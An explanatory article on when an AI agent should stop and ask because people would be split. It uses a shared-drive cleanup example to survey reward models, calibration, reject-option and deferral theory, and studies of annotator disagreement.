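# When an AI agent should stop and ask because humans would be split

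## What it means to stop and ask, and what a split among humans is

An AI agent carries out tasks through actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages, while an ordinary chatbot only answers in text. People direct agents with short instructions, which nearly always leave something open. Often the gap does no harm, because almost everyone who would give that instruction wants the same thing. Sometimes reasonable people would want different things, and then the agent has to pick one or find out which one the user wants. Research on when a machine should consult a person draws on statistics, decision theory and user interface design, and is much older than the language models inside today's agents.

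A team lead tells an agent with access to the company's shared drive to "sort out the old files in the team folder" and goes into a meeting. The folder holds several hundred documents that nobody has opened for two years. Suppose that, of 100 people who might plausibly give that instruction, none of whom has misunderstood anything, 60 would want the agent to archive the files, keeping them out of sight, and 40 would want it to delete them.

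Humans are split when a substantial share of the relevant people would want one option and a substantial share would want another. The definition has no exact cutoff. A division of 60 to 40 clearly counts, and 97 to 3 does not, though the 3 percent may mind a great deal. The relevant people are those who might give the same instruction in the same setting. Partners at a law firm, who have to keep records, might divide 95 to 5 over an instruction that would split people elsewhere.

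The agent in the team folder has six moves open to it:

- It can act, by archiving or deleting the files and getting on with its work.
- It can ask one question: "Should I archive these or delete them?"
- It can show options, for instance archiving everything, deleting everything, or deleting duplicates and archiving the rest, and let the team lead choose.
- It can take a reversible default and report it. Here that means archiving the files and telling the team lead that deletion is still possible.
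- It can hand the decision to someone else, such as the administrator who looks after the drive.
- It can decline, leave the folder alone and explain why.

The question in the second move is a clarifying question, which the agent asks the user before acting and whose answer could change what it does. Many agents instead use a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse a specific action the agent has already chosen, such as "Delete 412 files? Yes or no". A team lead who wanted the files archived can answer no, but the agent still won't know what to do instead. Handing a decision over to a human is called deferral. All of these take up somebody's attention, and an agent is over-asking when the expected benefit of its questions is smaller than the burden on the person asked.

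### How assistants learn from human comparisons

To notice that people would be split, an agent needs some estimate of what they would want. Much of what an assistant has learned about human preferences comes from comparisons, in which an annotator reads a request and two responses and picks the better one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this pairwise comparison among the simplest and most common forms of human feedback. People also compare two responses more easily and reliably than they score one, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.

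From these choices developers build a reward model, a model trained on human comparisons to score how good a response is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: take a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs a single number. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, then connects the scores to the annotators' choices. If response A has the score rA and response B the score rB,

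P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Equal scores give each option a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored option about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Suppose 100 annotators compare "archive" with "delete" for the team folder and 60 pick "archive". If p is the probability of picking "archive", the likelihood of those choices is p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰, which is highest at p = 0.6. The formula gives 0.6 when the score for "archive" is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

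This difference is the preference margin, and a small one means that the model barely favours one option. Scores of 3.41 and 3.00 give the same 60% as scores of −6.59 and −7.00, so a score of 3.41 by itself doesn't measure how good the response is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, states formally that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward.

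A designer should be careful about reading a margin of 0.41 as sixty people against forty. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one underlying strength and treats individual choices as noisy readings of it, so the forty who would delete appear as noise around a single ranking. A small margin can also come from people who don't care either way, rather than from a split. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback and automatic task verifiers as sources of labels alongside human annotators, and a margin fitted to AI or verifier labels is poor evidence of how humans divide.

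Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. For a request like the team lead's, an assistant that always takes the higher-scoring option will archive the files for all 100 people, which will be wrong for 40 of them. Such an assistant ignores the margin, which it could have used as a warning.

### Calibration

A model's probabilities are useful to an agent only if they are calibrated, meaning they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. To check this, a tester gathers all the predictions the model made with 70% probability and counts how many came true. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% did.

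A reward model can rank options correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gave "archive" 99%, it would identify the majority's choice but be badly wrong about the other forty people, and an agent relying on it would see no reason to ask. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure.

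Agents raise a further difficulty because they act in long sequences. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that calibration at every step does not guarantee calibration over the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and its 95% confidence in each is well calibrated. If the steps fail independently, all ten succeed in 0.95¹⁰ of runs, or about 60%. If the failures all occur in the same runs, because a misreading at the first step makes every later step fail, 95% of runs succeed.

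Lin and colleagues also measured four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline built on the step number, and averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. An agent's stated confidence is therefore, by itself, a weak reason to skip asking a question.

### From a hundred people to one user

The team lead is one person, who wants the files either archived or deleted. Why, then, should the agent care how 100 other people would split between those options?

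The split among humans is the agent's best starting estimate of what its user wants. Before the agent knows anything specific about this user, it knows only that the user belongs to the group of people who might give such an instruction, and that 60 in 100 of that group want an archive. The 60% reflects the agent's uncertainty about one person, which evidence about that person can reduce.

Suppose that last week the same team lead told the agent to clear out a downloads folder and then empty the recycle bin too. Suppose three quarters of the people who would delete the team files give instructions like this, as do one quarter of those who would archive them. Of the original 100 people, 30 deleters and 15 archivers then fit what the agent has seen, so the estimated probability that the team lead wants the files deleted rises from 40% to 30 out of 45, or 67%. A direct answer from the team lead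 would move it close to 0% or 100%.

A working system from the 1990s already followed this pattern. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read incoming email in Outlook and estimated whether the user would want to open the calendar or schedule an appointment. Its initial classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as relevant, and it retrained on the growing collection at intervals the user could set.

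The starting estimate can mislead if it comes from the wrong group of people. Paid annotators comparing short texts may split differently from team leads tidying a shared drive. Evidence about the user also carries over only partly from one situation to another. Someone who empties their own downloads folder without hesitation may be far more careful with files that colleagues rely on.

### Earlier rules for holding back

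The mathematics of declining to decide began with work on machines that read print. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on recognizing numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Smudges and worn type made some characters ambiguous. In a 1957 paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Chow proposed a machine with one channel for each character and another for rejection. The designer assigns a penalty to every outcome. The penalty is highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading, and some misreadings carry a higher penalty than others. For example, Chow noted that mistaking a four for an asterisk may be less serious than mistaking it for a nine, presumably because a stray asterisk in a sum of money is easy to spot. The machine then makes the decision with the lowest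 expected penalty.

Chow's second paper on the subject, from 1970, reduces this to one threshold when all errors cost the same. Let t be the extra cost of a rejection over a correct reading, divided by the extra cost of an error over a correct reading. The best rule is to reject whenever the most probable character has a probability below 1 − t. If a correct reading costs nothing, a manual inspection costs 1 and an error costs 10, then t is 0.1, and the machine should read only characters it is at least 90% sure of.

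The same paper shows that rejection catches would-be errors but also characters that the machine would have read correctly, and that the lower the error rate, the more of these correct readings are rejected for each further error caught. Chow proved that t is the fraction of would-be errors among the characters that only just fall under the threshold. With t at 0.1, the last hundred characters rejected contain about ten errors, and the other ninety go to a clerk unnecessarily. The same arithmetic holds for an agent's questions, if "correct" means what this user wants. Even under the best possible rule, most of the borderline questions will confirm what the agent was about to do.

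Chow's machine could only read or refuse, but Horvitz's LookOut could also ask the user about their intentions. It chose between doing nothing, asking and going ahead, according to the probability p that the user wanted help with scheduling. Each choice has one value if the user wants help and another if not, and its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by p and 1 − p. The figures below are made up for illustration and use Horvitz's scale from zero to one.

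| | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Opening the calendar is then worth p, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.1p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p. The program should do nothing if p is below one third, open the calendar if p is above roughly 0.78, and ask if p is in between. Horvitz's general result also has two thresholds, with dialogue as the best choice between them. The threshold for acting rises if the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted calendar window then does more harm. It drops if the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

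Horvitz also recommended "doing less", but doing it correctly, when the program is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Archiving instead of deleting follows the same advice.

Both schemes ignore how well the human would do. Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for rejection, as if the clerk read every smudge equally well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model screens for melanoma and does badly on the non-pigmented kind. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass all such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients do better when the model gives its uncertain verdict. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach is the special case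 in which the human's expected loss is constant.

The exact condition comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If every error costs the same and consulting the expert is free, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right about this case as the model's best guess is. For the team folder this separates two people whom an agent might approach. The team lead knows what the team lead wants, so deferring to them beats a 60% guess. An administrator who has to guess at the team lead's wishes, and would guess right 55% of the time, makes the outcome slightly worse. (The administrator may know of a retention rule that settles the matter, but that is a different reason for going to them.)

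In all of this work except Horvitz's, either the machine or the human decides. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy this can lose. It describes a task in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four answers is right. The machine sees only the first fact, perhaps something in a patient's vital signs, and the physician uses only the second, perhaps something the patient said. Each alone is right half the time, and no policy for choosing between them does better. If the physician tells the machine the second fact, the machine is right every time.

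A clarifying question lets an agent combine what it knows with what a person knows. For example, the agent has read the files and knows which are duplicates, the team lead knows what the files were for, and a good decision may need both. Pugnana and colleagues limit the share of cases in which the system may consult the expert. Under that limit, the best policy is to ask where the answer should reduce the expected loss the most. These may not be the cases in which the machine is least certain, because in some of those the expert's answer would not help.

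## Telling disagreement from indifference, ambiguity and error

The team-folder example assumed that the 100 people had misunderstood nothing and knew what they wanted. A designer working with real data can't assume either. Suppose the designer shows the team lead's instruction to 100 people, makes each pick "archive" or "delete", and gets a 60–40 split. At least five things could explain that split, and only some of them give an agent a reason to ask.

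- People want different things. Sixty would be unhappy to find the files gone, and forty would be unhappy to find them still there. Asking helps, because the team lead knows which group they belong to.
- Nearly everyone is indifferent. Most people picked an answer only because the designer made them. Asking wastes the team lead's time, and the agent should take whichever option is easier to undo.
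- The request has two readings. Some people took "sort out" to mean "get rid of", and others took it to mean "put in order". Asking helps if the question is about the meaning. People who read the instruction the same way may agree completely on what to do.
- Some judges made mistakes. Perhaps many of those who picked "delete" believed that the drive keeps deleted files for a month, and it doesn't. Asking for a preference won't correct this, since the team lead may believe the same thing. The agent should look up the drive's settings, and mention them if it asks at all.
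- The person has not made up their mind. The team lead has never thought about these files and will say whatever comes to mind, which might be the opposite next week. Asking helps only if the question gives the team lead something to decide with, such as a summary of what the folder contains.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, make a related point about people and agents working together: uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. (If the team lead's colleagues have conflicting interests in the files, the team lead's answer alone may not settle the matter.)

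### Why an average hides the cause

Suppose half of the people have a Bradley-Terry score gap of +3 in favour of archiving and the other half have a gap of −3. People in the first half each pick "archive" about 95% of the time and people in the other half about 5% of the time, so the average probability is 0.5. If everyone instead had a gap of 0, each person would pick "archive" half the time and the average would again be 0.5.

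Suppose half of one population prefers option A by 3 points and the other half prefers option B by 3 points, while everyone in a second population is indifferent. A reward model that gives each option one score would learn a gap of 0 from either population, and more data of the same kind would only make that estimate more certain. But if the gaps measure how much people care, guessing leaves half the people in the divided population 3 points worse off, an average loss of 1.5 points, and harms nobody in the indifferent one. A designer needs to know more than the average gap to tell the two populations apart.

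### Causes in real annotations

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of human judgments about chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing a significant preference, a slight preference or a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

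They counted a pair as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator recorded a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The exclusion removes many cases of near-indifference, but a pair still counts if one annotator strongly preferred one response and another slightly preferred the other. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

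The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the request to follow | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
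| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because the task seems beyond the assistant | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to carry out the request at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
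| Errors | False or broken content that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, and that over 75% of it involves factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements. They also tested standard reward models, which largely fail to detect these disagreements.

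Underspecified tasks are the category closest to an agent's problem. In one example, a user asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A short question would have settled which the user meant.

The share of disagreements attributed to each cause is a rough estimate. Zhang and colleagues based their list of causes on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them labelled 50 more from each to check their agreement, which was moderate. In samples of this size, a share of 20% could easily be off by eight points or more. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text afterwards, so an annotator who didn't care and picked the longer response on a whim would probably be counted under "verbosity". The pairs were chat responses, and the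 shares for actions such as deleting files could be quite different.

Evidence from medicine points more directly to the cases where a question could help. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied a dataset in which physicians judge whether a chatbot's medical answers meet set criteria. Other physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty.

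This finding is encouraging for clarifying questions, because a user can often supply missing information but can't resolve an open question in medicine. It is only a correlation, though, because nobody supplied the missing information and then measured the disagreement again. The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so an agent that asked whenever information was missing would still leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

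### What a forced choice leaves out

MultiPref's annotators could call a tie, but many datasets offer only two answers, so someone with no preference has to pick one anyway. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out exactly what such data can show when nobody can tell which answers came from the same person.

Count "archive" as +1, "delete" as −1 and no preference as 0, and assume that people with no preference toss a fair coin when forced to choose. Three numbers then describe a population:

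- μ is the average answer, or how far the population leans towards archiving.
- α is the share of answers that would be 0 if people could give that answer.
- τ is persistent disagreement. Each person has an average answer over many askings, and τ is the variance of those averages across people. It is high when people hold steady, opposite views, and 0 when everyone has the same tendency.

The probability of seeing "archive" in a forced choice is (1 + μ)/2, so a 60% result gives μ = 0.2. The main theorem is that the data fix nothing else. Any α from 0 to 1 − |μ| fits them equally well, and so does any τ from 0 to 1 − α − μ². With μ at 0.2, as many as 80% of the people might have no preference at all. Here are three populations that all produce 60 picks against 40:

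| | Two camps | Mostly indifferent | Everyone wavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the 100 people are like | 60 always want to archive, 40 always want to delete | 20 always want to archive, 80 have no preference | Each picks "archive" 60% of the time |
| α | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| τ | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chance that a person asked twice changes their answer | 0% | 40% | 48% |
| Expected answers if "no preference" is allowed | 60 archive, 40 delete | 20 archive, 80 no preference | 60 archive, 40 delete |

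In the mostly indifferent population, 40 of the 80 people who toss a coin choose "archive", as do the 20 people who actually prefer it, for a total of 60. An agent has good reason to ask a user from the first population but very little reason to ask one from the second. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on the forced choices alone can reliably tell such populations apart, however many answers the designer collects.

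Allowing a "no preference" answer measures α directly, and so identifies the indifferent population. It can't separate the two camps from the waverers, because both still split 60 to 40. To tell those two apart, the designer has to ask the same people the same question twice. In all three populations, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time, and subtracting the rate at which people change their own answer from this figure gives exactly τ/2.

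Repeats alone aren't enough either. If each of the 100 people had no preference on 80% of occasions and wanted to archive on the rest, they would contradict themselves 48% of the time, the same rate as the waverers. A designer needs both repeated pairs and "no preference" answers to recover all three numbers. The paper's worst-case guarantees require sixteen times as many repeated pairs as "no preference" answers.

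Saravanan and colleagues also propose that an agent query or abstain if α is high, personalise if only τ is high, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. Designers should be careful about querying or abstaining when α is high, because in this model the answer 0 can mean a tie, a refusal, indecision or options the person finds impossible to compare. Someone who finds the options hard to compare may welcome a conversation, but someone who doesn't care will not. A form with separate answers for "either is fine" and "I can't decide" would distinguish them.

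All the experiments use simulated data, and the proofs rely on assumptions that may not hold for real people. If people with no preference tend to pick the first option on the screen instead of tossing a fair coin, the forced choices provide even less information. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, the estimate of τ will be too high.

Real comparisons suggest that indifference is common where results are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare responses from different models, and found that ties become more frequent as models become more evenly matched. Among the most evenly matched pairs, the median share of ties was 21.1%. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that such ties are a legitimate sign that people value the options equally, not noise, and keeps them separate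 from disagreement between annotators.

With three or more options, cycles in majority preferences can also help distinguish disagreement from noise. Suppose one person ranks archiving above deleting above leaving the files alone, another ranks deleting above leaving above archiving, and a third ranks leaving above archiving above deleting. Each person is consistent, but a majority prefers archiving to deleting, deleting to leaving, and leaving to archiving. *TASTE* (2026), which presents a dataset of designers' rankings of AI-generated graphics, uses such cycles as a test. Cycles are rarer than among random rankings if people share one weak ordering and differ only by noise, and more common if there are several factions with unrelated orderings. The test can't detect a split between only two factions, because the larger one wins every comparison and no cycle can appear.

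### People who have not made up their minds

Few studies ask the same person twice, and those that do find a good deal of inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions, then repeat the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They again preferred the response they had called "much better" 73.9% of the time, but the one they had called "slightly better" only 58.6% of the time. The second figure comes from 29 comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Still, it supports treating a slight preference as weak evidence of what someone will want later.

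In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined the causes of such changes. They found 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. They judged that in 25 of these cases the content offered no plausible basis for a preference. In 14 more, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot from whatever consideration was on their mind. Someone gave ratings of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

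Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each type. A developer should drop or downweight ratings that reflect no preference, and ask better questions when people form their preferences while answering. If annotators misread the task, the developer should fix the task or screen the annotators. They recommend methods that preserve the disagreement only for genuine preferences. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't measure how common each type is among ratings in general.

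Repeating a question also doesn't show whether people understood it the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently every time. A high τ can therefore come from different readings of a request as well as from different wishes. A designer who wants to know which should ask people what they took the request to mean.

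People can also be wrong about what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On 200 occasions, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their pick. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected.

The participants were reading unfamiliar text with nothing at stake. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, and a team lead would presumably notice if the agent deleted files they had asked it to keep. Still, the result is a reason for an agent to be careful about treating agreement as confirmation. If it tells a user "You prefer archiving" and the user goes along, that is weak evidence that the user ever had that preference.

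### Response time as a sign of strength

People tend to answer faster when they feel strongly. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick choices, gives a reason. In the model, a person adds up noisy impressions of two options and chooses the first if the total reaches b, or the second if it reaches −b. The total drifts at a speed v, the difference in how much the person values the options, so a stronger preference tends to reach a boundary sooner. The probability of choosing the first option is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2bv.

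The average time to a decision is (b/v) × tanh(bv), or b² if v is 0. If b is 1, the divided population, with gaps of +3 or −3, has a drift of 1.5 in one direction or the other and an average time of about 0.60. The indifferent population, with a gap of 0, has an average time of 1. Response times can therefore distinguish the two populations, even though both split evenly in their choices.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to recover how strongly a population favours an option on average. If sixty people slightly prefer to archive and forty badly want to delete, archiving gets more votes, but the average preference may be for deleting. The paper proves that choices and response times together identify this average, even when each person is anonymous and makes only one choice.

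In another test, with 98 people choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, the method scored about 0.998 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the average of the individuals' preferences. Using choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994, so the gain was small. The proof also assumes that everyone is equally cautious, sharing the same b. The method estimates an average, which is 0 in both the divided and the indifferent population, so a designer looking for a split should look at the times themselves.

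Differences between people are the main practical problem, since a slow reader with a strong preference can take as long to answer as a fast reader with a weak one. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of comparable answers, such as those from a single annotator. In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training using 61% to 83% as much data, and shuffling the response times removed the advantage.

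Real reading behaviour is harder to interpret. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs so that annotators had to reveal it with the mouse. Three people judged each pair. Agreement was lower when reading times were longer, as the theory would suggest, but higher when annotators re-read a response, even though re-reading looks like hesitation. De Langis and colleagues also note that someone who reads only a little may have found the choice obvious or may have been careless. An agent whose user approves something within a second can't tell which explanation applies.

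### The split depends on who answers

In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

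Some of that 9.2% must be due to chance, because each group had only two members. If every annotator, expert or not, had a 60% chance of preferring the first response, two groups that each agreed internally would still pick opposite winners 43% of the time. But some evidence suggests a real difference. Jha had three AI models judge the same pairs, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. If the two groups were interchangeable, the models should have agreed with both about equally often.

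Removing unreliable annotators can also change the result. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated the content as more harmful, so the inconsistent ones had been making it look less harmful.

A designer who finds a split should check whether people disagree within groups or between them. Suppose 60 people would archive a team's files and 40 would delete them, but nearly all of the 60 work in finance and nearly all of the 40 work in marketing. The overall split looks close, but an agent that can see which department the team lead works in can usually predict the lead's choice, so it has little reason to ask.

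## Predicting how people would divide

The 60–40 split over the team folder came from asking 100 people. An agent can't do that mid-task, so it has to estimate the split from the request and the options. The preference margin is the easiest estimate to try, because developers who have trained an assistant often already have a reward model to compute it with.

### Small margins do not find divided pairs

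Zhang and colleagues tested how well small margins identify the pairs on which annotators had strong and opposite preferences. They trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, some on the majority's verdict for each pair and others on every annotator's verdict, and also tested two larger published models.

The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen divided pair a higher score for division than a randomly chosen undivided pair. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, no better than guessing. The same models picked the response annotators preferred 64% to 68% of the time, so they had learned something about what people prefer, but their margins didn't predict where people disagree.

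The average margins suggest why. One model's predicted helpfulness scores for the two responses in a HelpSteer2 pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. A small margin is therefore a better sign of indifference, when asking would be pointless, than of division. Training on every annotator's verdict, which should pull the margin towards 0 for evenly divided pairs, also shrank it for agreed pairs, from 1.57 to 0.68, and AUROC stayed below 0.5.

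A language model prompted to compare the responses named a winner for 76% of the MultiPref pairs that strongly divided annotators, about the same as the 73% for pairs on which they agreed.

### Predicting the spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts the spread of scores people would give as well as the average. Zhang and colleagues built one that works as follows:

1. For each response, the model predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. Together these define a bell curve of the scores that different people would give.
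2. For two responses A and B, the gap between one person's two scores also follows a bell curve. Its mean is μA − μB and its variance is σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB, where ρ is the correlation between people's scores for A and for B.
3. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie. A gap of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction counts as a slight preference, and a larger gap as a strong one.
4. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of annotators who give that answer. Training brings these shares closer to the real ones.

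Suppose two pairs both have a mean gap of 0.2, but the standard deviation of the gap is 0.2 for one pair and 2 for the other. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs the same margin. The predicted answers are very different:

| | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefer A | 0% | 26% |
| Slightly prefer A | 7% | 18% |
| Tie | 93% | 20% |
| Slightly prefer B | 0% | 17% |
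| Strongly prefer B | 0% | 20% |

(Rounding makes the last column add up to 101%.) With a standard deviation of 0.2, nearly everyone is indifferent, so the agent can take either option. With a standard deviation of 2, almost half have a strong preference, and they disagree about which option is better.

The researchers ranked pairs by how divided people would be, using |μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB), where λ is a weight they tuned on separate examples. They treated low values as a sign of a split. AUROC rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the model picked the preferred response as well as ordinary models did. Another of their models predicts what share of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and flags responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s. Its AUROC on HelpSteer2 was 0.65.

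These detectors work better than the margin but are still weak. Suppose 11% of all pairs are strongly divided, as in MultiPref, and an agent flags the 20% with the highest division scores. If the scores of divided and undivided pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.62 means only about 18% of the flagged pairs are divided, and the agent misses about two thirds of the divided pairs.

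Another limit of the mean-and-variance model is that it uses the correlation ρ in training but leaves it out when ranking new pairs. Suppose an agent compares deleting the team's files now with deleting them tonight. People who want to keep the files dislike both plans and everyone else likes both, so both standard deviations are large. The model therefore predicts a split, even though hardly anyone cares which of the two plans the agent follows.

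The other limit is that a bell curve has only one peak. If half the people have a gap of +3 and the other half have a gap of −3, the matching bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. It predicts 13% ties when there are none, and puts 31% of people strongly on each side when the actual share is 50%.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bell curve with a model that turns random noise into a score step by step, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Running the model many times on one response produces a collection of scores, which can have several peaks. Wang and colleagues compared these collections with repeated human annotations and found more separate peaks where annotators disagreed more.

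They also trained a version on pairwise choices alone, using a fixed, artificial gap between the winner and the loser. A designer should be wary of treating peaks from that version as camps, because Saravanan and colleagues proved that forced choices can't distinguish camps from indifference. A more flexible model doesn't add the missing information.

### Asking a language model for percentages

Training a model to predict the spread works best with labels from several annotators per example, which many designers don't have. They can instead ask a language model, "Of 100 people who might give this instruction, how many would want the files archived?"

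*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions of how annotators would divide with real annotations of hate speech, emotions and chatbot responses. In one method, the model estimated the percentage of annotators who would choose an answer. In the other, the researchers asked it ten times for the most likely answer and counted the results. The estimated percentages matched the human split more closely in over 90% of comparisons. This is probably because if 60 of 100 people would archive the files, ten correct guesses at the most likely answer would all be "archive" and show no split. Counting was better at identifying the majority's answer.

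Ni and colleagues also compared models trained mainly on checkable rewards with models trained on human feedback from the same base models. Checkable rewards come from problems such as maths and code, where a program can verify the answer. On items that strongly divided annotators, the models trained on checkable rewards did better in only 18% of comparisons. On a random sample of items, the results were mixed. Making these models reason for longer rarely helped.

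Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. On strongly divided chatbot pairs, models trained on human feedback had an average error of 20 percentage points when they reasoned step by step and 27 when they answered at once. Models trained on checkable rewards averaged 24. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which two models, one of each kind, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the model trained on checkable rewards reasoned as if everyone would apply the labelling instructions in the same way, while the other considered people's different backgrounds. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones often combine both kinds of training, so the comparison may not hold for them.

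Training on human labels helped a lot on some tasks. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models on thousands of examples, each labelled by several people. For hate speech, the variance of the better model's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the variance among annotators, compared with 0.46 for the best large model without examples in its prompt. For chatbot responses, which are closer to an agent's choices, the small models reached only 0.02 and the best large model 0.23.

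The small models nevertheless had the lowest error on the strongly divided chatbot pairs, about 9 points. That is only slightly better than a model that always answers 50%, which is off by 10 points when five people split three to two and would be useless for deciding when to ask.

Results from 2026 also favour asking a model for the whole distribution. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared language models' predictions with two large surveys of public opinion. On the General Social Survey, the distributions that models stated directly differed from the real ones by 0.011 to 0.023, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. Distributions built from single answers differed by 0.056 to 0.090. However, the models may have learned some of these survey results in training, because such results are widely published, whereas nobody has published a survey about the team folder.

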